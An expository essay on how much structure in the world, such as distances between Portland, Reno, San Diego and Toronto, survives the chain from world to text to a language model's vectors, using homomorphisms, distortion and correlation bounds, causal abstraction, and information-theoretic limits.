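# Whether structure survives the passage from world to text to language model

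## The chain from world to text to model, and what it means to preserve structure

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Many current models also take in images, but a model that learns from text alone receives only what people have written about the world. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much of the world reaches a model through text, and about whether what reaches it is about the world at all.

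Cities make a convenient example, since nobody disputes where they are. Portland (the one in Oregon), Reno, San Diego and Toronto lie at fixed distances from one another:

| km, rounded | Portland | Reno | San Diego | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 0 | 710 | 1,500 | 3,390 |
| Reno | 710 | 0 | 790 | 3,360 |
| San Diego | 1,500 | 790 | 0 | 3,480 |
| Toronto | 3,390 | 3,360 | 3,480 | 0 |

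People write sentences about these cities. A few state a distance or a direction, but most are about casinos, beaches, hockey or the weather, and reflect geography only indirectly. Developers train a model on these sentences, and the model turns each city's name into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Vectors also have distances between them, so one can make a second table like the one above and measure how closely the two agree.

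### Mappings that keep relations

A *relational structure* is a set of items and the relations among them. The four cities with their distances are one such structure, and the same cities with the relation "west of" are another. The choice of relation matters because a mapping can preserve one relation and destroy the other.

A *homomorphism* is a mapping under which items related in one structure have images related in the corresponding way in another. If R is a relation in the first structure and S is its counterpart in the second, a mapping f is a homomorphism when R(a, b) always implies S(f(a), f(b)). Several items may share one image. Suppose f sends each city to its time zone, so that Portland, Reno and San Diego go to Pacific time and Toronto goes to Eastern. Let R be "no further east than", and let S be the same comparison between zones. Whenever one of these cities is no further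 east than another, its zone is no further east than the other's, so f is a homomorphism. It is lossy because the three western cities share a zone, and the zones alone don't show which of them lies furthest west.

Mapping each city to its state or province does not preserve the relation "west of". Reno is west of San Diego, but Nevada is mostly east of California.

An *isomorphism* is stricter because it is one-to-one and preserves the relations in both directions, so S(f(a), f(b)) also guarantees R(a, b). If someone writes Portland, Reno, San Diego, Toronto in a row, "left of" among the words matches "west of" among the cities exactly. The row doesn't preserve distance, because San Diego is one place from both Reno and Toronto even though Toronto is much farther away.

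Real mappings tend to be worse than this. A *partial mapping* leaves some items without an image: a guidebook to the Pacific coast may be right about Portland and San Diego but omit Reno. An *approximate homomorphism* preserves relations only up to some error, or only for most items. When the relation is distance, one measure of the error is the *distortion*, the largest difference between a distance in one structure and the corresponding distance in the other. A sketch map that puts Reno 600 km from San Diego and gets the other five distances right to within 100 km has a distortion of 190 km.

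*Composition* means applying one mapping and then another. Here the first mapping takes a city to its name in a body of text, and the second takes the name to a vector. A short proof shows that if each mapping preserves a relation exactly, so does their composition. But text has no obvious counterpart to distance. One could use the distances that sentences state outright, or *co-occurrence statistics*, which record how often words appear near one another compared with chance. These statistics contain some geographic information because places in the same region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather (Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*).

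### Likeness between relations

None of these definitions requires an image to look like the thing it stands for. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman made this point about the mind in 1970. They had people judge how alike the shapes of American states are, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements showed much the same pattern. Shepard and Chipman used the term *second-order isomorphism* for a match between relations among representations and relations among the things represented, without any likeness between a representation and its object. Whatever stands for a square in someone's head need not be square, but it ought to be closer to whatever stands for a rectangle than to whatever stands for the taste of a persimmon. Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, contrast this with a first-order isomorphism,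 in which each representation resembles its own object, and they complain that an inner copy only postpones the work of making sense of the world. Shepard's claim was somewhat weaker than the word "isomorphism" suggests. In a passage quoted in *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, he requires that relations among imagined objects "to some degree mirror" those among the same objects as perceived. Neuroscientists now routinely measure this kind of match with representational similarity analysis. As *The topology of representational geometry* describes it, researchers tabulate the dissimilarities between all pairs of items in each of two systems and then correlate the two tables, commonly by rank. The table of city distances could be one of these tables.

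Philosophers have a related notion, *structural representation*: a representation whose content depends at least partly on a match between its own relations and those of what it represents. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, valued such representations because people can draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation, as when someone lays a ruler on a map to learn how far Reno is from Portland. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, defined the match as a homomorphism and distinguished a representation's content from its target. The homomorphism determines the content, meaning what the representation could represent, while someone's intention or a causal link determines the target, the object it actually stands for. A map can therefore be wrong, because its content may not fit its target. Yildirim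 and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, applied the notion to language models, asking how far the models' abilities draw on homomorphic representations of things and processes in the world.

### How a model comes by its vectors, and how a probe reads them

Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the training process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Pretraining rewards the model for placing Reno correctly only where that helps it predict the next token. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and on answers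 that people have ranked.

Inside the model, every token starts as a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates the vector, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens in the passage. A layer with n units yields n numbers for each token, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains how to treat them as a point in n-dimensional space. *Model geometry* means the distances and directions among such vectors. In the model Pythia-2.8B, Barenholtz found that 97% of the place and person names studied spanned more than one token, with a median of three. To represent a city, researchers therefore commonly take the vector at the last token of its name, some layers in, when attention has had a chance to combine information from the whole name.

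An older and simpler kind of vector, the *static word vector*, is a compressed record of which other words a word occurs with. Each word has only one vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property, such as latitude, from a model's vectors. The best-known case with places is Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They took Meta's Llama-2 models, already trained, ran 39,585 place names from around the world through them, and saved the vector at the last token of each name in every layer. Then they fitted a linear probe. If a place's vector is (a₁, …, aₙ), the probe predicts its latitude as

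w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A linear probe predicts a place's latitude as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations (plus a constant), and it predicts longitude in the same way with a second set of weights. The weights are chosen to minimize squared error on some of the places, with a penalty on large weights, and the probe is tested on places left out of the fitting. For the largest Llama-2 model the probe reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. For places within New York City it reached 0.36. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses probing, with a small neural network as the probe, on five layers of models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families.

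A high score on a linear probe for latitude shows only that places line up from south to north along some direction in the model's space. The other few thousand dimensions may vary with language, population or fame, and all of them count towards the raw distance between two vectors. So a probe could read latitude well even if the distances between vectors match the distances between places poorly.

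The probe is also trained on true coordinates, so some of the geography it finds may come from that training. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that marks only which country a place is in. A probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country, put every place at its country's centre, and score well, though the map would be in the probe rather than the model. They add that a model may not use a property that a probe can read from it. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors for the same places and got an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. This is well below the result for Llama-2, but the vectors record only which words appear together. Finding coordinates with a probe therefore does not show whether a model has a map or only a regional vocabulary.

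### Two links inside "world to text"

The passage from world to text has two links. People form concepts of the world by perceiving it or learning about it, and then they put some of what they think into words. Yildirim and Paul include both links when they describe worldly content as "projected into text by the humans perceiving" situations, taking part in them and talking about them.

People's memory of geography already distorts spatial relations. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, recount an experiment by Stevens and Coupe (1978), who asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno from memory. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe's explanation was that people remember how the states lie and work out the positions of cities from that, rather than storing the position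 of every city relative to every other. On this account, people rely on the city-to-state mapping, which does not preserve "west of".

Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Stanford students drew arrows to show the direction from one city to another, and 80% of the 56 who got the pair New York and Santiago put Santiago to the west, though it is to the east. Tversky argues that people remember North and South America as more nearly lined up than they are. When another group chose between a true map of the Americas and one altered to line them up, 65% picked the altered one. Most people make errors like these in the same direction, so the errors won't necessarily cancel out when a model learns from a million writers.

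More information is lost when people put what they know into words. Someone who knows exactly where Reno is will still write "up in Nevada" or "not far from Tahoe", because that is all the reader needs. But information reaches text by several routes, which differ in quality, and some of it hardly passes through anyone's mental map. A table of coordinates in an encyclopedia comes from surveying, and whoever typed it in may not have known whether Reno is east or west of San Diego.

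Fulman and colleagues expected language models to repeat the human errors, for reasons at every link in the chain. Mistaken beliefs get into text, writers simplify geography, and a model may follow strong verbal associations where these conflict with the map. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, all long superseded, each direction question ten times. None of the three ever gave the right direction between Rome and Philadelphia (Rome is further north). A wrong answer does not show which link failed. GPT-4's answer about Portland and Toronto helps a little, because the model printed both cities' correct coordinates and still misjudged which is further north. The accurate figures had evidently reached the model through text, but it did not use them in its answer.

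### How much arrives, and what it is about

Researchers can measure how much of the cities' arrangement reaches the model's vectors, at least for a chosen relation and a chosen set of places. Whether the arrangement makes those vectors *about* the cities is a separate question. Four pebbles on a beach might happen to lie in the same proportions as Portland, Reno, San Diego and Toronto without being about anything. Conversely, the people in San Diego who pointed northeast had Reno's direction wrong, but they could hardly have been wrong about Reno unless their belief was about Reno.

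Pebbles can match a structure by pure coincidence, which is why most philosophers who favour structural representation also require that the system use the match. Williams points out that a language model's vectors may match the statistics of the words people use, and that those statistics may match the world. The model might then succeed at its task because of its match with text, while its match with the world is a side effect. One would expect a higher probe score for latitude whether the model used its match with the world or only its match with text.

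## How error builds up when approximate mappings are composed

The proof that exact homomorphisms compose takes two lines. Let f map things in the world to their counterparts in text, let g map those counterparts to vectors, and let R, S and T be the corresponding relations in the world, the text and the model.

If R(a, b), then S(f(a), f(b)), because f is a homomorphism.

If S(f(a), f(b)), then T(g(f(a)), g(f(b))), because g is a homomorphism.

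So R(a, b) always implies T(g(f(a)), g(f(b))), and the composition is a homomorphism. The same argument works for a chain of any length.

The proof still allows a composition to lose a lot of information. If f merges several items into one, g can't separate them again, because it receives only their shared image. In the earlier example, cities were mapped to time zones. If a second mapping sends both zones to a single item, "North America", the composition is still an exact homomorphism for "no further east than", because North America is trivially no further east than itself. The composition has no error, but it carries no information about where any of the cities lie.

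### Distances

Real mappings have errors, and for distances the errors add. Suppose the distortion, the largest error in any distance, is e for f and d for g. For any two cities, write w, t and m for their distance in the world, in the text and in the model. Then

|w − m| ≤ |w − t| + |t − m| ≤ e + d

*Fundamentals of Theory of Continuous Gromov–Hausdorff distance* (Bogaty and Tuzhilin, 2025) states this more generally, for mappings that may leave items out or give one item several images. The only requirement is that at least one item has an image under the composed mapping.

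The earlier sketch map has a distortion of 190 km. If someone copies it and adds a distortion of 100 km, the copy's total distortion is at most 290 km. It reaches 290 km only if the copyist shortens the line from Reno to San Diego, already 190 km too short, by the full 100 km. If the copyist lengthens that line by 100 km instead, it is only 90 km too short, because the second error partly corrects the first.

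Neither text nor a model's vectors come with distances in kilometres, so the bound means nothing until someone chooses a scale. The scale affects the bound because a step that enlarges distances also enlarges the errors already in them. Copying the sketch map at twice the size, for example, doubles its errors. If the first step preserves distances to within e, and g multiplies distances by L to within d, then the whole chain multiplies the original distances by L to within Le + d.

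One can also measure error as a stretching factor. If the first mapping preserves every distance to within a factor of 1.1 and the second to within a factor of 1.2, their composition preserves distances to within a factor of 1.32, since the factors multiply. The better measure depends on the use. An error of 50 km hardly matters in the distance between Reno and Toronto, but it could put a suburb in the wrong state.

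### Order

For many purposes, it is enough to know that x is nearer to y than to z. In the worst case, the chain lengthens the shorter distance by e + d and shortens the longer one by the same amount. This order is therefore guaranteed to be preserved only if the original distances differ by more than 2(e + d).

Reno is 80 km nearer to Portland than to San Diego, but the sketch map already reverses this order, with San Diego 600 km from Reno and Portland at least 610 km. Reno is also 2,650 km nearer to Portland than to Toronto. A combined distortion of 290 km cannot reverse a gap above 580 km, so this comparison holds in both the sketch and the copy.

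The four cities give twelve comparisons of this kind:

| Combined distortion e + d (km) | Comparisons sure to survive, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 400 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,400 | 0 |

Toronto is almost the same distance from all three western cities, so the order of those distances is among the first things we can no longer guarantee. At a combined distortion of 400 km, the only comparisons still guaranteed are the six that place one western city nearer to another than to Toronto. In general, coarse structure remains guaranteed under more distortion than fine structure does. A comparison with a small gap may still survive by chance, so we have to measure how much fine structure a given language model has lost.

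### Missing items

Suppose a gazetteer describes 90 of 100 towns, and a program has usable vectors for the names of 80 of the same 100. In the worst case the 10 towns missing from the gazetteer and the 20 missing from the program are all different, so at least 70 towns get through. If the gaps are independent of each other, one would expect 72. If they overlap completely, 80 get through, and real gaps probably do overlap a good deal, because a town that few people write about is likely to be missing from both. (The answer is also 72 if the 80% counts only towns that the gazetteer describes. Coverage figures often leave this unclear.)

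When a mapping loses items, it loses a larger share of the relations between them, because a distance between two towns requires both towns. If 70 of 100 towns are kept, only 2,415 of the original 4,950 pairs remain, slightly less than half.

Distortion doesn't measure how much a mapping leaves out. A map that shows only Reno has zero distortion. Anyone who reports the distortion of a partial mapping therefore needs to report its coverage too.

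### When nobody has matched the items

So far it has been clear which name goes with which city. Mathematicians can also compare structures whose items have not been matched in advance. A *correspondence* pairs every item in each structure with at least one item in the other, and the *Gromov–Hausdorff distance* is half the smallest distortion of any correspondence. (With infinitely many items there may be no smallest distortion, only a limit that the distortions approach.) Two finite structures are at distance zero exactly when their items can be matched one to one so that all the distances agree.

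*Lectures on Hausdorff and Gromov-Hausdorff Distance Geometry* (2020) shows that composing two correspondences gives another correspondence. The distortion of the composition is at most the sum of the two distortions, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance from world to model is at most the distance from world to text plus the distance from text to model. This generalizes the e + d bound.

Merging all of a structure's points into one gives a Gromov–Hausdorff distance of half the structure's largest distance, or 1,740 km for the four cities. But the search for the best correspondence does not use names. If a model's geometry matches the map perfectly and its vectors for Reno and Toronto are then swapped, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance stays at zero, while the distortion under the actual names rises from zero to 2,690 km. The measure suits questions about a structure's overall shape, but the distortion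 of the particular mapping is more useful for checking whether the vector for "Reno" is in the right place.

### Correlations

Researchers who compare a model's geometry with something else usually report a correlation, as in representational similarity analysis, and seldom a distortion. Correlations are much harder than distortions to combine across a series of mappings.

A finding about New York Yankees batters, retold in a column carried by Good Morning America, provides an example. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. Yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated, presumably because triples take speed and home runs take strength.

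Geographic structure can be lost between a map and a language model even when the correlation at each step is fairly high. Suppose the similarities between cities in a body of text reflect geography and language equally, and the two are uncorrelated for those cities. The text similarities then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the map. If a model picks up only the part that reflects language, its similarities also have a correlation of about 0.71 with the text's, but zero correlation with the map.

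How bad can it get? Take a table of distances, subtract the average from every entry, and treat the entries as the coordinates of one long arrow. The correlation between two tables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Angles obey the triangle inequality: the angle between world and model is at most the angle between world and text plus the angle between text and model. If the two links have correlations r and s, both positive, then the end-to-end correlation is at least

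rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Schubert (2021) derives this formula in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* to speed up searches through large collections of text. With r = s = 0.8, the two angles are about 37° each and add up to 74°, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.28. With r = s = 0.7, the angles add up to slightly more than a right angle and the bound is −0.02, so a positive third correlation isn't guaranteed. *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if r² + s² exceeds 1.

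*Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (2014) shows that three correlations between 0 and 1 can occur together exactly when their angles satisfy the triangle inequalities. Some set of tables therefore attains the lower bound whenever it is not negative, so the bound cannot be improved in that case.

Even when two correlations are strong, the loss from chaining them can exceed the sum of their separate losses. An exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that if both correlations are at least 1 − ε, the third is at least 1 − 4ε. Two correlations of 0.95 can therefore leave a third just over 0.8. This happens because, when the angle between two variables is small, their correlation's shortfall from 1 grows with the square of that angle, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the shortfall.

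This matters whenever someone combines results from different studies. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) addresses this problem and looks for the ranges of two correlations that guarantee a given level for the third. Suppose one team finds that people's judgements of how far apart cities are correlate with the map, and another finds that a model's geometry correlates with people's judgements. These findings alone don't establish that the model's geometry correlates with the map. If both correlations are about 0.87, the formula above guarantees only a correlation of 0.5 between the model's geometry and the map. Guaranteeing 0.8 takes about 0.95 for both. The formula also applies only if both teams used the same pairs of cities.

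### Scores that one can chain

Adding up losses along a chain requires a measure of dissimilarity that obeys the triangle inequality, and one minus the correlation doesn't. Two links with correlations of 0.8 have dissimilarities of 0.2 each, but the dissimilarity of the whole chain can reach 0.72, well above their sum of 0.4. One minus the absolute correlation does obey a weaker rule, according to *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (2022). The dissimilarity of the whole is at most twice the sum of the parts, and the paper reports that no smaller multiplier will do. For two links with correlations of 0.8, the rule limits the chain's dissimilarity to at most 0.8, which is too loose a bound to be very helpful.

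Violations also occur in real data. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, looked for them in two large collections of representations. (Alex Williams, a statistician, is not the Williams who wrote the paper on structural correspondences.) The first collection held the responses of neurons in 48 regions of the mouse brain to the frames of a film clip. The second held the internal states of 2,000 small image-recognition networks. To compare two regions or networks, they aligned one set of responses with the other as closely as possible and took one minus the resulting correlation as the distance. Then they checked whether the distance between any two members was greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

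Among the brain regions, 17 of the 1,128 pairs had at least one such violation. Among the image networks, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs had at least one at the networks' first layer. Standard representational similarity analysis, which uses rank correlation, produced violations in 14 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions. So the problem may affect about one pair in a hundred or one in ten, depending on the data. Williams and colleagues had expected more violations in large collections whose members are very similar to one another. That is awkward because people feel safest reasoning from one link to the next when the match is close.

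The repair is to take the arccosine of the correlation, which turns it back into an angle. The new numbers rank pairs in the same order as the old ones, but they satisfy the triangle inequality. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) also covers rank correlations, so the same repair works for the scores of representational similarity analysis.

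When the score involves an alignment step, the permitted alignments must also be reversible and leave lengths unchanged, as rotations and reflections do, and carrying out two of them in a row must count as a permitted alignment. Williams and colleagues call the resulting measures *shape metrics*, because statisticians compare shapes in much the same way, turning one to fit the other and measuring the remaining difference. The choice of measure somewhat affected how they grouped the brain regions by similarity. The groupings based on the old score and the shape metric agreed only to about 85%.

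A linear probe's R² isn't even symmetric. Predicting latitude from a model's vectors generally gives a different score from predicting the vectors from latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's score for place names measures the whole chain directly, from world to model, and could not have been calculated by adding the R² scores for the two links.

### Chains of causal models

Besides distances and similarities, causal relationships are also worth preserving. A causal model lists variables and describes how each depends on others. People use it to predict the effect of an intervention, such as turning up the heating. An *abstraction* replaces a detailed causal model with a simpler one. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) examines what happens to the error when someone simplifies a model and then simplifies the result.

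Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one machine, and the second removes the influence of the other. They first compare the models' predictions, with both machines at their highest setting, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first step has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39, but the total error is 1.52, well above their sum of 0.61. The total is so large because the original model puts the temperature above the bottom of its scale in 39% of cases and the final model in only 0.01%, and the divergence rises sharply when a model gives a tiny probability to something common. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which the error of each step is arbitrarily small and the total is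 arbitrarily large.

They then switch to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on how much a single outcome reveals about which of two distributions it came from. For each abstraction they take the largest error over all interventions the simpler model allows, and prove that the error of a composed abstraction is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. In the air-conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the composition has an error of 0.37.

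The proof needs both the triangle inequality and the condition that later processing does not magnify existing differences. Rischel and Weichwald give a small example in which a mapping sends two points at distance 1 to two points at distance 2, which doubles the error. This doubling corresponds to L = 2 in Le + d.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, note that the error of a composition can be smaller than the error of its first step. This can happen if the second step discards the details that the first step got wrong. For example, a sketch map that misplaces Reno by 190 km is still good enough for someone who only wants to know which cities are in the west. The paper also gives a causal version of the "North America" problem. In its example, one abstraction of a model of smoking and lung cancer has an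 error of about 0.385, while another has an error of zero but is worthless because it collapses the whole model to a single point. To catch such cases, the paper proposes a second measure, which translates the simple model's predictions back into the detailed model's terms and calculates how much information was lost.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, prove a similar bound for the average error over interventions instead of the largest one. The total error is again at most the sum of the errors of the links, and if the first link is exact, the total equals the error of the second. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they need an extra term and an extra assumption.

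The main assumption is that the interventions used to test the different links are compatible. Roughly, if someone picks an intervention on the coarsest model, then a matching one on the middle model, and then a matching one on the most detailed model, the resulting mix of cases must be the same as the mix used to test each link separately. This is a demanding condition for a chain that passes through text. Suppose one researcher tests how well text describes the world by drawing towns at random, and another tests how well a model has learned the text by asking about capitals. Each average error may be correct for the cases tested, but the sum of the two doesn't bound the error of the whole chain.

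An average can also hide rare failures. A model that is completely wrong on 1% of interventions and right on the rest has an average error of no more than 0.01. Méloux and colleagues show that if an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the number of interventions needed to detect the error grows in proportion to 1/p.

Neither Rischel and Weichwald nor Méloux and colleagues treat text as the middle model. To apply their bounds to text, someone would have to specify which change to a description corresponds to which change in the world. That is easier for their examples, such as air conditioners, gases and computer chips, than for trillions of words written by people with different purposes.

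### What to expect from a typical chain

The bounds on distances and correlations all describe the worst case, in which the second link's errors add as much as possible to the damage done by the first. There may be no reason to expect that. The post *When is correlation transitive?* calculates an average instead. If the tables are drawn at random, subject only to the two links having correlations r and s, the expected end-to-end correlation is rs.

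| Correlation of each link | Lowest possible end to end | Average for random tables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

When the two links are equally strong, the highest possible value is always 1. The average lies exactly halfway between the two extremes.

For large random tables like these, the result would rarely be far from the average. A hundred cities give 4,950 distances, and with two links at 0.8 the end-to-end correlation would typically fall within about 0.01 of 0.64. A value near 0.28 would be extremely unlikely. Similarly, if the distance errors of the two steps are independent and each is typically about 100 km, the combined error is typically about 140 km, not 200.

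But the errors of people and models are not random draws. Moving one city on a map changes its distance to all 99 others, so the entries in a table of distances depend heavily on each other. More importantly, the two links can share a cause. Tversky found that most people misremember the Americas in the same direction, lining the two continents up too neatly. If a model also tends to tidy up what it learns, the second step adds to the first error, and the chain comes closer to the worst case. If instead the model draws on thousands of writers whose mistakes differ, or on a table of surveyed coordinates, it may end up nearer to the map than most of the text it learned from. Comments below the post make the same point in general terms: the product rs is a sensible estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about how the three quantities are connected. (It is exact if the links are linear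 and the middle table screens off the world, meaning that once one knows the middle table, the world tells one nothing more about the model.)

The product is still a useful benchmark when someone has measured all three correlations. Suppose a map correlates at 0.7 with a table of text similarities, the text table correlates at 0.7 with a model's table, and the map correlates at 0.8 with the model's table. A correlation of 0.8 is possible, but it is well above the product of the other two, 0.49. The most likely explanation is that the model learned some geography from features of the text that the similarity table leaves out.

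## How much information about the world can pass through text

Philosophers studied chains like this one long before language models, but in terms of information rather than distances and correlations. In the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske argued that information can pass down a chain without loss. If the sound in someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) calls this the *Xerox principle*: if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C.

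Dretske's strict definition of information guarantees the principle. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes its probability exactly 1. With a lower threshold, each link in a chain could carry information while the whole chain carried none. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, a model's vector made it 0.91 probable that people write a certain sentence about Reno, and the sentence made it 0.91 probable that Reno is in Nevada. The probability that both links hold could then be 0.83 or lower, which is below the threshold. Dretske also thought any threshold below 1 was arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking doesn't know that it is red.

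By this standard, hardly any sentence carries information about where Reno is, because writers make mistakes. Dretske allowed people to ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as a break in the doorbell's wiring. But Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that children sometimes ring and run away, so a ringing bell doesn't guarantee a visitor. A writer's mistake about Nevada is at least as ordinary as that prank, so it can't be ignored as far-fetched either.

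In *Probability and information* (1983), the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected to the definition. He gives the example of a lawyer on holiday whose office knows only the travel plans. The plans are information about where the lawyer is, even though they leave room for doubt. Physicists also learn from Geiger counters, which miss some particles and click when there are none. Dretske had complained that if the links in a chain are imperfect, information fails to arrive even though no single link loses it. Suppes answered that information decays a little at every link, which is "exactly what we expect in the real world".

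Suppes seems right about text, but part of Dretske's worry remains. If links can be imperfect, something must rule out a chain in which every link is good but no information gets through.

### When support reaches the end of the chain

Scarantino's own proposal is that a signal carries information about a state of affairs when it changes the probability of that state. This covers the examples of the lawyer and the Geiger counter, but the relation isn't transitive. Learning that a town is in Hawaii raises the probability that it is in the United States, and learning that a town is in the United States raises the probability that it is on the North American mainland, but learning that it is in Hawaii rules the mainland out.

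The chain fails because "in the United States" does not screen off "Hawaii" from the mainland. Someone who already knows the town is American still learns a great deal from hearing "Hawaii". Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved in *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity* (1983) that probabilistic causation passes down a chain when the middle stage screens off the first from the last, and Tomoji Shogenji made the same point about probabilistic support in 2003. In *Screening off generalized* (2021), Atkinson and Peijnenburg suspect that Reichenbach already knew this, since *The Direction of Time* contains the necessary algebra.

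That algebra also shows how much support arrives. Let p be a fact about the world, r a state of a model, and q a pattern in text that screens off p from r. Then

P(r | p) = P(r | q) P(q | p) + P(r | not q) P(not q | p)

and the same holds with "not p" in place of p. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

P(r | p) − P(r | not p) = [P(q | p) − P(q | not p)] × [P(r | q) − P(r | not q)]

Suppose writers often mention harbours for 80% of coastal towns and 20% of inland ones, so being on the coast raises the chance of frequent mentions by 0.6. Suppose a certain state occurs in a model for 90% of the towns with frequent mentions and 20% of those without, a difference of 0.7. Then the state occurs for 76% of coastal towns and 34% of inland ones. The difference is 0.42, which is 0.6 × 0.7.

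Neither factor can exceed 1, so the chain is never stronger than its weaker link. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji prove a more general version of this result for many measures of support and apply it to testimony, where one person reports what another has said.

The figure of 0.42 assumes that a model can learn about the coast only through mentions of harbours, but writers also mention ferries, beaches and fog, and a model may learn from those too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example of information bypassing the middle stage of a chain. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had haemophilia, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If Alice carried the gene without having the disease, Rupert's chance of inheriting the disease was one half. If we know only that Leopold had it, Rupert's chance is slightly higher, because Alice might have had the disease herself, and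 then Rupert would have been certain to have it. So the start of the chain can support the end more strongly than the middle does. The effect comes from sorting Alice into only two categories, "carrier" and "not a carrier". With three categories (healthy, carrier, haemophiliac), Alice's condition screens off Leopold's from Rupert's completely.

The whole of a model's training text is much more likely to screen off the world than a single pattern in text, which is like the two-way sorting of Alice. Support can also get through when the screening off is incomplete. Suppes proved in 1986 that if p supports q and q supports r, then p supports r as long as p never lowers the probability of r once we know whether q holds.

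### Correlations

A similar product appears when researchers compare tables of distances. Let r now be the correlation between a map and a table of text similarities, and s the correlation between the text table and a model's table. The text table fails to account for some of the variation in the map and some of the variation in the model's table. If c is the correlation between these two leftovers, the end-to-end correlation, as *When is correlation transitive?* derives it, is

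rs + c√((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

When the leftovers are uncorrelated, c is zero and the correlation is just the product rs, which is 0.64 for two links at 0.8. When c is negative, the model's departures from the text tend to be in the wrong direction, and a c of −1 gives the worst case from the previous section. A positive c makes the correlation higher than the product. For example, if c is 0.5, the same two links give 0.82.

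Screening off makes c zero when all the quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, as Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) note in *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy*. For other distributions they prove a weaker result about *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that can be obtained by first transforming each of two quantities. If the middle stage of a chain screens off the first from the last, the maximal correlation between the first and last is at most the product of the maximal correlations of the two links. This upper bound may be very high. If the text includes a table of coordinates, for example, looking them up gives an almost perfect correlation between world and text.

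### A ceiling on information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between two things, written I, is the number of bits by which learning one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other. If text screens off the world from the model, then

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

This is the *data processing inequality*. It holds because the text screens off the model from the world, so the text and model together carry no more information about the world than the text alone, and the model alone can't carry more than the two together.

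Suppose a town is equally likely to be in any of eight regions, which is three bits of uncertainty. If writers reveal only whether it is in the eastern four or the western four, the text carries one bit about the region. A model that learns only from this text can at best narrow the town down to four regions and guess the right one a quarter of the time.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, apply the inequality to numerical records, such as an insurer's claims, that someone has summarized in words. They work with a company, Duo Dimensio, and argue for models that learn from the records directly. If a question has m possible answers, and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one, then any model that relies on the description errs with probability at least

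(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

With 1,025 possible answers and six bits left over, the model is wrong at least half the time. Neither its size nor its training appears in the formula. (The bound is also quite loose. If the six bits come from 64 equally likely candidates, the best guess is wrong 98% of the time.)

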